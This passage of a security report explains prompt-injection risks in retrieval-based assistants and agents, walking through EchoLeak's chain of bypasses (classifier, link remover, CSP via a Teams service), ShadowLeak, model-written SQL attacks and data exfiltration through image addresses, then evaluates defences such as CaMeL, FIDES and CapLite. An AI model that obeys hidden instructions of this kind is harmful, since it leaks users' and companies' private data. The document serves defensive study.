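A small ε means the outputs are almost equally likely with or without the document. The term δ allows for a small probability of failure. If δ is zero, no adversary in the membership game can guess correctly with probability greater than e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
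| 3 | 20.09 | 95.3% |

Privacy losses add up over repeated questions. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, the total can reach 3 after 30 answers, which is enough for a nearly certain guess. Differential privacy therefore also needs a query limit. Its guarantee applies to single documents, so the ε for a supplier with ten contracts in the store is ten times as large.

Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding noise during the search. The software adds a random number, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, to each document's relevance score and keeps the k highest-scoring documents. They conclude that a document's presence can then change an adversary's behaviour by at most δ. Their definition guarantees this limit only when ε is zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it permits a difference of 46 percentage points.

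They don't measure how much the noise reduces answer quality, but the leave example illustrates the problem. With ε = 1, the random number has an average size of 1. The policy page on parental leave scored 0.96 and the page on travel expenses scored 0, so noise of that size would often put the travel page first. In a store of 100,000 chunks, the right page would rarely reach the model.

A search can never return a document that is not in the store. Under differential privacy, it can therefore return a document that is in the store with a probability of at most δ, which has to be tiny. A search that met this definition would almost never return any particular document, so adding noise to the scores cannot provide the guarantee while the model still receives the documents themselves.

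Developers can instead add the noise later, to a result that combines many documents. This works for questions that many documents help answer, but not for those that depend on a single document. For example, only one page gives the company's parental leave policy, and a private system would have to answer almost the same way without that page. The company has no reason to hide its policy pages from staff, so it can exempt them from this protection.

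Adding noise works better for the contracts. Suppose a supplier asks how common 60-day payment terms are, and 140 of the company's 200 contracts have them. Ordinary code can count them and add noise with an average size of 1, and the answer will still be useful. The same noise would make a count of two too inaccurate to use, but the company should withhold a total that small anyway.

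## When the model's output reaches a database or a browser

Counting contracts or people on leave requires a database query. Developers can't foresee every question, so some let the model write queries that go straight to the database. The model's written answer goes to a browser, which may contact other computers as it turns the answer into a page. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output. Possible results include XSS in the browser, and SSRF or an attacker's code running on the server.

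### Queries that the model writes

Suppose the company connects its assistant to a table of leave records, and employee number 17 asks how many days she has taken. The model writes a query and supplies the value 17 for the placeholder:

`SELECT SUM(days) FROM leave_records WHERE employee_id = ?`

She then asks who has been off sick. The model writes another query, with the value "sick":

`SELECT employee_id, days FROM leave_records WHERE kind = ?`

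Both queries pass their values separately to prevent SQL injection, but the second still returns everybody's sick leave. Parameters stop values from changing a query structure that the developer fixed in advance, but here the model chooses the table, columns and conditions after reading her question. A filter that searches her message for SQL would also miss the problem, because she typed an ordinary English sentence.

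Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) studied such attacks in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, using chatbots built with LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software. In the direct form, a user asks the chatbot to read or change records that it should leave alone. Rules in the system prompt did not reliably prevent this. In the indirect form, one user saves an instruction in a record, and the model reads it while answering another user. The model may then write an additional query that the second user never requested. This resembles the Admidio flaw, except that the model composes the dangerous query from the stored text, whereas Admidio's code inserted the stored text directly into a query.

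The seven models in that study are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the design flaw does not depend on the model. The vulnerability record CVE-2024-23751 describes the same flaw in LlamaIndex, a library for building RAG systems. In its example, someone asks in plain English to delete a table of student records, and versions up to 0.9.34 might translate the request into SQL and run it.

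Whether this is a bug is debatable, because the library was designed to turn requests into queries and it did. To reject unauthorized requests, it would need the user's identity and permissions, which the English sentence doesn't contain.

### Limits that the database can enforce

A database can restrict a query regardless of who wrote it. The simplest restriction is a read-only role, an account that can read certain tables and change nothing. The model could still write the command to delete the student records, but the database would reject it. The restriction has to come from the account's permissions. Checking that the text begins with SELECT is not enough, because a SELECT can call functions that change data, and a second command may follow the first.

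A read-only role would not stop the query about sick leave. It also would not stop a query that combines several large tables and keeps the database busy for an hour, so the developer needs limits on running time and the number of rows returned.

Row-level security restricts reading. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query on that table. If employees may see their own leave records and managers may see their teams', the database treats employee 17's question about sick leave as:

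`SELECT employee_id, days FROM leave_records WHERE kind = ? AND (employee_id = 17 OR manager_id = 17)`

She gets her own sick leave and, if she manages anyone, theirs. The model cannot leave the condition out, because the database adds it.

This works only if the number 17 comes from her login session and the model can't change it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rules don't apply by default to the account that owns the table, so an assistant connected through that account would bypass them. Developers also often store the employee's number in a session setting that any query can change. That is safe when developers write all the queries, but if the model writes its own, a malicious prompt could get it to change 17 to 18. Giving each employee a separate database login, with no right to switch to another, avoids both problems.

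Row-level security can also make answers wrong without any warning. For example, a director might ask how many people in her division will be on leave in August. If the true number is nine but she is allowed to read the records of only two of them, the database counts two and the assistant reports two as the division's total. Nobody has broken a rule, but she may plan the summer around the wrong number.

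Pedro and colleagues proposed a similar protection for the LangChain chatbots. Their software rewrites the model's query, replacing each table with a subquery that contains only the asking user's rows. This is useful where the database has no row-level security, but the software has to handle every form of SQL the model might produce. They also suggested putting the user's own records in the prompt beforehand, which avoids a query but suits only small amounts of data.

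Fixed query templates give the developer the most control. The developer writes a set of parameterised queries, such as one for a person's leave balance and another for the number of people on leave in a division. The model picks a template and supplies the values, but can't change the query's structure. The director's question can have its own template that returns a total without exposing names. Code must still check the values, because the model could pick the right template and fill in a colleague's number. This approach is less flexible, because the assistant can't answer a question that has no template.

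Building search filters can be split between the model and ordinary code in the same way, as in Chen and Taipalus's medical prototype. The model may turn "emails from this supplier since March" into a filter on the sender and the date, but ordinary code should then add the permission condition, because an injected instruction could make the model omit it.

### How a picture can carry data away

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark headings, lists, links and images. The chat page converts the Markdown to HTML. A careful developer escapes any scripts, as they would in a stored comment, but often keeps links and images because users find them helpful.

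An image in the model's output can leak data because the browser requests the image's address as soon as it displays the page, and that address can include almost any text. Suppose a hostile email leads the assistant to put an image in its answer, with a confidential contract price at the end of the address. When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server receives the price and can log it. If the server returns a single transparent pixel, the employee notices nothing. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI security, calls this Markdown exfiltration. A link can leak data the same way, but only if somebody clicks it.

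Escaping scripts does not prevent this, because no script runs. Denying the assistant any tool for sending messages does not help either, because the browser communicates with outsiders on its behalf, which the developers may not realize.

A company can use two ordinary web controls against this. The chat software can remove external links and images from answers, and the site can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which the page may load images and other material. Other programs need such controls too. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's current entry on output handling covers any program that automatically fetches addresses from a model's output, and terminals that act on control codes in the text.

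### EchoLeak, one control at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an organisation's emails, files and chats, had both of these web controls. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, got past them in the EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker sends one email. When the recipient later asks Copilot an ordinary question, the search retrieves the email, and the answer sends internal data to the attacker.

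| What the attack needed | Control in the way | How the attack got past it | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI | Model |
| An external link in the answer | Software that removes external links | A second Markdown notation for links, which the software did not recognise | Web |
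| An external image, to avoid the need for a click | The same software | The same notation, which also works for images | Web |
| A browser willing to fetch the image | The CSP | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address | Web |
| No mention of the email in the answer | Copilot's references to its sources | An instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons | Model |

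The email also had to rank highly in Copilot's search, even though the attacker couldn't predict what the employee would ask. Aim Labs sent a long email in which every section repeated the instructions under a heading on a common subject, such as leave of absence or training new staff. Once Copilot's software had split the email into chunks, at least one was likely to be close to whatever the employee asked.

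The team had considered a more technical method, in which an attacker randomly changes the spelling and characters in copies of one message so that they could scatter across the index. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, such changes lowered a text's cosine similarity with the original to as little as 0.7. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings worked.

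The email told its reader to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the address, and no control applied to this step. An outsider's email should not have been able to refer to the company's internal data, but Copilot had put both in the same prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged user running a program that has its owner's permissions. In Hardy's terms, Copilot was a confused deputy.

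The web controls failed in ways familiar to web developers. The link remover caught links written in one notation but missed those written in another. Removing links from the finished HTML would be more reliable, because both notations produce the same kind of link there. The CSP correctly listed Microsoft's own domains, but one of them would fetch any address it was given. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies this step as SSRF. A site can close that gap by removing forwarding services from the list.

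The classifier is harder to fix, because the same sentence can be a reasonable request to a person and a harmful instruction to a model. The missing source reference is easier to fix, because ordinary code can show the employee a list of every document that entered the prompt, without relying on the model's output.

Copilot's controls did not prevent the attack, but they made it harder. The link remover stopped ordinary links, and the CSP stopped requests to the attacker's own domain. The first route that Aim Labs found around the CSP, through SharePoint, would have required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a complete failure of Copilot's isolation mechanisms, which seems a little harsh.

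Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers did not have to install anything, but according to Ravia, no available setting could have protected them before the fix. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence of exploitation outside the research. The attackers' requests would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft may have had useful logs to check, which would make its finding more credible than one based only on not having noticed anything unusual.

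Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. The gap may reflect different views of how far the damage extends. Under the standard scoring formula, a flaw that anyone can exploit remotely, without logging in or needing a user to click anything, scores 7.5 if it exposes all the data in the vulnerable component and does no other harm. If the attack also affects other components and lets the attacker alter some data, the flaw scores 9.3. Neither score measures how likely an attack is.

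Researchers had shown before EchoLeak that chatbots could leak data, but Ravia says the earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or document, or tightly limited what an attacker could steal. In EchoLeak, Copilot's search fetched the malicious email itself, so the user did not have to point Copilot to it. By Xu and colleagues' test, EchoLeak therefore counts as a retrieval risk, even though two of the controls it bypassed came from ordinary web development.

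### SearchLeak and ShadowLeak

In SearchLeak, from June 2026, the instruction reached the assistant through a link, and the document store was only the target. The company's defences against hostile documents are of little use here, because the attacker's words would arrive as if the employee had typed them, even if the company inspected every incoming email, labelled every source and excluded all text from outsiders. The authorisation filter would not block the search either, because the search runs with her permissions.

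A chat service can reduce this risk by displaying any text that came from a link and submitting it only after the employee presses a button. Some people will press the button without reading, but the attack then works only if the employee submits the text and the model follows it.

Retrieval plays a different role in each attack. Without the document store, EchoLeak's email would never have reached the model. SearchLeak's instruction would still have reached the model, but the attacker would have found little worth stealing.

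ShadowLeak also arrived by email but sent the data out by a different route. Radware, a security company, disclosed the attack in September 2025. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could search a user's Gmail account and browse the web. An email contained a hidden instruction to collect personal details from the mailbox, add them to a web address and open it. Both the agent and the program that opened the address ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its account.

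| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction was | An email in the store | A link | An email in the user's mailbox |
| What the store contributed | The instruction and the data | The data | The instruction and the data |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Opened the link | Asked the agent to work on her mailbox |

The route by which data leaves affects who can detect an attack. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made a request that her company could in principle log, though it went to a Microsoft address and would have looked routine. In ShadowLeak, the data never passed through her browser or the company's network on its way to the attacker, so a strict CSP would have made no difference. Only OpenAI could restrict the addresses that the agent opened or see that it had opened a strange one. The company could have declined to connect its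 mailboxes to the agent, but it would have lost the service it wanted.

Restricting those addresses is difficult. Willison writes that Anthropic designed the web-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to avoid such leaks, and that in 2026 Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design. Even a program that opens only addresses from an approved set can leak information through which address it opens. If an attacker prepares 26 pages, one for each letter, and the model opens the page that matches the first letter of a password, the visit reveals that letter.

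### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting systems open to this kind of theft. A system is at risk if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any of the three should prevent the theft, since the attacker needs something to steal, a way to give instructions and a way to receive the result. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes the trifecta as one of two ideas that dominate how practitioners think about designing AI agents.

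All three attacks fit this pattern. EchoLeak combined internal files, a stranger's email and an image that the browser fetched. ShadowLeak combined a mailbox, a stranger's email and an agent that could open web addresses. SearchLeak combined the documents in the store with the wording in the link, and it must also have had some way to send data out.

The rule would have been harder to apply beforehand. A developer checking an assistant for exposure to untrusted content would probably look at the documents in its store. If these were only policy pages and personnel files, the developer might conclude that outsiders had no way in, and would miss an attack like SearchLeak. Anything that can fill in the message box is also a source of untrusted content. A developer who checked only the browser for ways data could leave would miss ShadowLeak.

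The rule treats each ingredient as present or absent, but a developer has to judge whether a control really removes it. Microsoft had tried to remove the third ingredient, a way to send data out, by deleting links and restricting images, but EchoLeak showed that Copilot could still send data to an unknown server. For the company's assistant, the third ingredient is still the best one to try to remove. Staff need the private documents and the purchasing department needs the emails, but few of them would miss images from other people's servers.

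The trifecta also covers only data theft, so a system can pass Willison's test and still do serious damage. The fraudster who gets a false bank account number into an answer doesn't need private data or a way to send it out of the company, because the clerk makes the payment. An instruction that leads a model to delete a table doesn't need them either.

### What the incident record counts

EchoLeak did no known harm, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed outside research. The OWASP project behind the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* gathered some evidence for its 2026 edition. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For this one, the project tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents, according to its founder, Steve Wilson (OWASP, 2026).

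The project collected 7,714 incidents. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), written by one of the people behind the ranking, lists the sources as CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV, which record software flaws, and AIAAIC, which records harm involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the incidents, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Those 6,639 incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and the experts' vote made up the rest. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement.

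Prompt injection came first in the vote and 12th in the incident record, so on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. In the published list it stayed first. How it did so isn't obvious from the weights. A simple weighted average of the two ranks would be:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure, in second place, as the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If both ranked it second, its average would be 2, better than 3.75, so OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks or made an allowance for prompt injection.

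OWASP offers an explanation for the low incident count, which it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument that because security teams fight injection hard, "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The low count would then reflect defensive effort rather than a small risk.

This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three of the four sources mainly record software flaws, whether or not anybody has exploited them, so defences that block attacks don't remove the records. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number but no known victim. Web developers have fought SQL injection for much longer than prompt injection, with a more dependable remedy, and it still came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking of published vulnerabilities. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their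 techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with defences strong enough to push prompt injection down to 12th.

RockCyber attributes this to under-reporting. A CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no version number and no patch, and the vendor may deny that anything is broken, as in the dispute over whether LlamaIndex had a bug. A provider that fixes a hosted service also has less reason to publish a record, because customers have nothing to install. Each record counts once, however many people use the product. Over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

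Classification could lower the count further. Ravia links EchoLeak to three of OWASP's categories, while Reddy and Gujral map its steps to five. If each incident gets only one label, an attack that starts with injection may be counted as information disclosure or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power than it needs. Help Net Security's June article attributed most of the AI agent incidents it discussed to prompt injection, and noted that OWASP links it to six of the ten risks on its separate list for agents. Prompt injection can therefore look rare in a database that sorts incidents by damage, even when it is a common cause.

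The attacks may also be infrequent, as searches of the public web by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google suggested. Criminals can still make money from ordinary phishing, which requires no knowledge of a company's assistant. But successful attacks would be easy to miss because, as RockCyber points out, a model following a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer that monitoring software classifies as normal operation.

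Under-reporting and low frequency together explain the ranking better than successful defence does, but nobody has the data to say how much each contributes. A useful count would have to show how many hostile texts reached assistants, how many changed an answer and how many caused a loss. Public databases record none of these systematically.

The vote may have been small. Press accounts mention hundreds of practitioners, but RockCyber reports roughly 29 survey respondents. Both may be true if hundreds of people worked on the document and only about 29 answered the survey. In that case, a few different answers could have changed an entry's position.

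RockCyber also reports how well the vote and the incidents agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The two rankings may be unrelated or may agree moderately well.

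Unlike injection, misinformation ranked near the bottom among the experts and near the top in the incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The choice of sources may account for some of the difference. A chatbot's false answer generally falls outside the scope of a vulnerability database but within that of a database of harm, so changing the mix of the two would change the ranking.

RockCyber recommends spending first on the risks that rank highly on both measures, then adjusting for the company's own exposure. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, second and third on the list, are the clearest cases. That supports starting with the permissions on the company's document store and the rights of the account that runs the model's queries. The company can also block external images without waiting for better figures on prompt injection, because doing so takes little work.

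## System designs that limit a misled model

Blocking external images closes one route by which data can leave the company's assistant, whatever the model writes. Other designs apply the same idea more widely. They assume the model will sometimes obey hostile text, so they use ordinary code to limit the harm.

### Privileges that fall when the model reads

David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. He credits this rule to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who writes to the purchasing address can't open personnel files or change a purchase order, so under this rule the assistant can't either once the stranger's email is in its context window.

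Suppose the company has also let its assistant send emails and update purchase orders. The rule affects a purchasing clerk's requests differently:

| Request | What the rule prevents | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's delivery date | A hidden instruction that sends or changes something | Nothing |
| Put the new date in the purchase order | A hidden instruction that changes the price or the address | The update, which she has to make herself |
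| Reply to the supplier's complaint | A reply that carries internal data | The reply |
| Say which account to pay | Nothing, because the assistant only answers | Nothing |

If a prompt contains text from several parties, the assistant keeps only the rights that all of them have. A clerk who asks about holiday dates could lose access to functions because the search returned a supplier's email about holiday deliveries.

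*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to compare an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes, because an attacker could get the calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. The assistant fails if an injection can make it also send a password-reset code.

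Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted content. The proof holds for any plan and any wording of the attack, under simplifying assumptions such as one tool call per injection. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because if the assistant reads a supplier's email, then a contract price, and only then loses the right to send, an injected instruction can make it send the price before the withdrawal. The proof also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since an agent barred from every action would meet the standard.

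### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gets some of the lost functions back by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send Omar, a colleague in purchasing, the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. A planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but no stored text. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

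```
email = latest_email(supplier)
date = isolated_model("Which delivery date?", email)
send_email(to = Omar, body = date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line fetches the email and stores it as `email`, without showing it to the planning model. The second line passes the email to another model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here a date. If the email contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, this isolated model may try to follow it, but the worst it can do is return a wrong date.

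The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may access it (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*).

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's address | The clerk's request | Anyone |
| `email` | An outside sender | The purchasing department |
| `date` | An outside sender, through the isolated model | The purchasing department |

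Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for sending email. The company's policy might require that the recipient come from the user's request and be allowed to read the message. Omar meets both conditions. If the clerk had named someone in the personnel department, the interpreter would have stopped, because only purchasing may read supplier emails. It would also have stopped if the program had taken the recipient's address from the supplier's email.

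CaMeL can track who wrote what because each value passes through its interpreter separately, whereas an ordinary RAG system loses this information as soon as the model starts to answer. When the software can't determine which of several inputs shaped a result, it must treat all of them as having shaped it.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. It pairs the tasks with hidden instructions that serve an attacker's goal. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, but the figure warrants caution because they don't give the rate without the defence and their reference for CaMeL leads to a different paper.

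In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL's code on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware, and compared CaMeL with other defences, including their own.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
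| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that worked on undefended models, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks and used over three times as many tokens. Much of the loss came from models that could not write a working program. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs ended without a working program, even though CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repair. In the Gemma-4 family, that share fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew.

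A company that rents a leading model would therefore probably lose less. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a similarly low completion rate (30%) and no successful attacks with GPT-4o-mini, which is also small by current standards.

Progent does worse on security because the agent's own model writes the list of permitted actions. Attacks got through when the model made that list too permissive. By contrast, a model's mistake in a CaMeL program usually makes the task fail.

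CapLite uses code, not the model, to identify from the tools' descriptions which actions change something. The model must commit to all of those actions before it reads any results. Each recipient, amount or account must then appear in the user's own request. If a clerk asks for a reply to whoever complained last, the address appears only in the email, so the software has to ask the clerk to confirm it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama designed CapLite and chose the comparison, but its result of zero follows from its design. They also checked logs from over 25,000 runs and found no violations.

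### FIDES and the choice of when to look

CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing any results. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one action at a time. Each piece of data has a label for trust and a label for its permitted readers. If z is derived from x and y, then

trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

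As the agent works, the software applies the safe rule for stored summaries to every value, including z, to determine who may read it. FIDES allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. It can also require that every recipient of a message be permitted to read its contents.

FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted by replacing untrusted results with variable names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions. This is the same rule of falling privileges, except that the model can postpone or avoid the drop.

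FIDES offers a middle course when a task depends on one fact. If the clerk wants Omar told only if the supplier has confirmed Friday, FIDES can ask an isolated model that must answer yes or no, and reveal only that answer. A hostile email can still turn a no into a yes, but a one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction. A choice among eight options carries three bits, and a policy can limit how many bits are acceptable.

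Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without these restricted answers. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also allowed none once it had the same checks, but it then lost far more of its usefulness in three of the four settings:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
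|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks would still fail even with a perfect model, because they require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

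The zero excludes three attacks on FIDES with checks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection. Across all the agents they tested, the removed cases included actions that the policy allowed and attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. These exclusions are fair for a test of the policy, but a person who relied on an altered text might still count the attack as successful.

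### Six patterns

CaMeL's approach is one of six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six limit what hostile text can do, but make the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile stored text can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model | Summaries, and any request nobody foresaw |
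| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email | Actions chosen in response to a document |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, which the software combines | Change the result for its own document | Answers that need several documents read together |
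| Dual LLM | A planning model handles an isolated model's results by name only | Change the text behind a name | The planning model's own reading of the text |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program before it reads anything | Change the values that the program handles | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes the final answer | Influence that answer | Answers fitted to the user's wording |

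Context minimisation protects more against attacks in the user's message than against attacks in documents. The fixed query templates for leave balances are a form of action selector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that RobustRAG's separate answers resemble map-reduce.

Limiting a model to a fixed list of tools may not stop an attack. In one example, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection can still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The plan therefore has to fix the commands' arguments as well as their names.

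For an agent's plan to limit a misled model, the software has to enforce it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that wrote a plan first but used it only as guidance. Attacks succeeded 79.05% of the time, compared with 90.55% for agents that decided step by step.

### Where the guarantees stop

None of these designs protects the clerk who asks which account to pay. In CaMeL, the isolated model would read the fraudster's email and return the false number, and the interpreter would display it. FIDES by default treats an answer to the user as harmless. CapLite does not protect answers either, and Xu, Liu and Nakayama excluded from their attack count the 20 test cases in which the attacker wanted only to insert a sentence in the final reply.

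The labels could still help the user. The interpreter records that the account number came from an outside sender, so ordinary code could display that source beside the number, or refuse to show any account number that did not come from the register of verified accounts. The guarantee would then cover the number's origin, but only if someone had written the policy.

Programs that choose their next step based on a document's contents have a related weakness. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to cancel an order if the supplier can't deliver, and otherwise to confirm it. A stranger poses as the supplier and writes that delivery is impossible. The program then cancels the order as the clerk asked, based on a false claim, even though the stranger injected no instruction.

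*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity, which means that outsiders can't add steps to the plan, from data-flow security, which means that they can't corrupt the values passing through it. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity, so an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing a step already in its plan. The paper calls this branch steering. In one of its attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and an agent that operates a computer screen clicks on it because its plan includes dismissing cookie notices.

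*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) reports tests of these attacks on 101 tasks. They succeeded 89.5% of the time against agents with separated models and 94.4% against ordinary ones. The paper proposes setting limits in advance on what each branch may do and where it may lead. In the clerk's case, the cancelling branch could be limited to orders below a certain value. The tested agents had no such limits. They also worked with web pages, where a click has no fixed meaning, which makes a policy harder to write than it would be for a tool called "cancel order".

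A policy can also be too loose. For example, it might let the assistant email colleagues after it has read any data, because no data leaves the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could then have the assistant ask a colleague to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert.

CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's message. In an attack like SearchLeak, where a link supplies that message, the planning model would write the attacker's program and the interpreter would label its contents as the clerk's own. The limit on who may read the data could still stop the theft, but only if the policy applies it to trusted requests too. FIDES can let a trusted request override this limit so that users can share data deliberately.

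Labels on data also do not hide everything. Costa and colleagues guarantee that secret text does not flow directly into a message, but someone who can see the order and choice of the agent's tool calls may still infer a little about what it read. This is how the 26 prepared web pages reveal a password's first letter.

### Asking a person

When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, rely on such approvals. Copilot's chat in one popular code editor can read without approval but needs it for other actions. Too many requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

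Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, therefore treat approvals as a drawback. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES because the undefended agent could act freely, when a real one would have had to keep asking for approval. They report a loss in task completion of up to 30% under those comparisons. Their system, Prudentia, adds a planning model to FIDES that is given the policies and can plan around them. The results below are for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

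| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 16 to 17 | 59.1% |

The experiment by Kolluri and colleagues had no human participants. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would stop the harmful ones. The experiment therefore measures how often the software would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would stop harmful actions.

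Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user vouches for a document instead of each action. If an email lists ten things to do, one approval replaces ten. This is convenient, but each approval is harder to judge. A clerk who vouches for the fraudster's email in her mail program won't see the white text under the signature, so the software would have to show her the extracted text that the model will read.

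Human approval protects better when it covers the exact action. Dongol examines an agent that may send one email after its user approves a reply. An injected instruction can make the agent use that permission first to send private data. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the agent can send only an email identical to the approved one. The user still has to notice anything wrong with the text, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

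The clerk made the payment to the fraudster herself, so it already had human approval. A second confirmation click would add nothing unless she had a way to check the account number, such as calling the supplier on a telephone number that did not come from the email.

### Work that fits a plan

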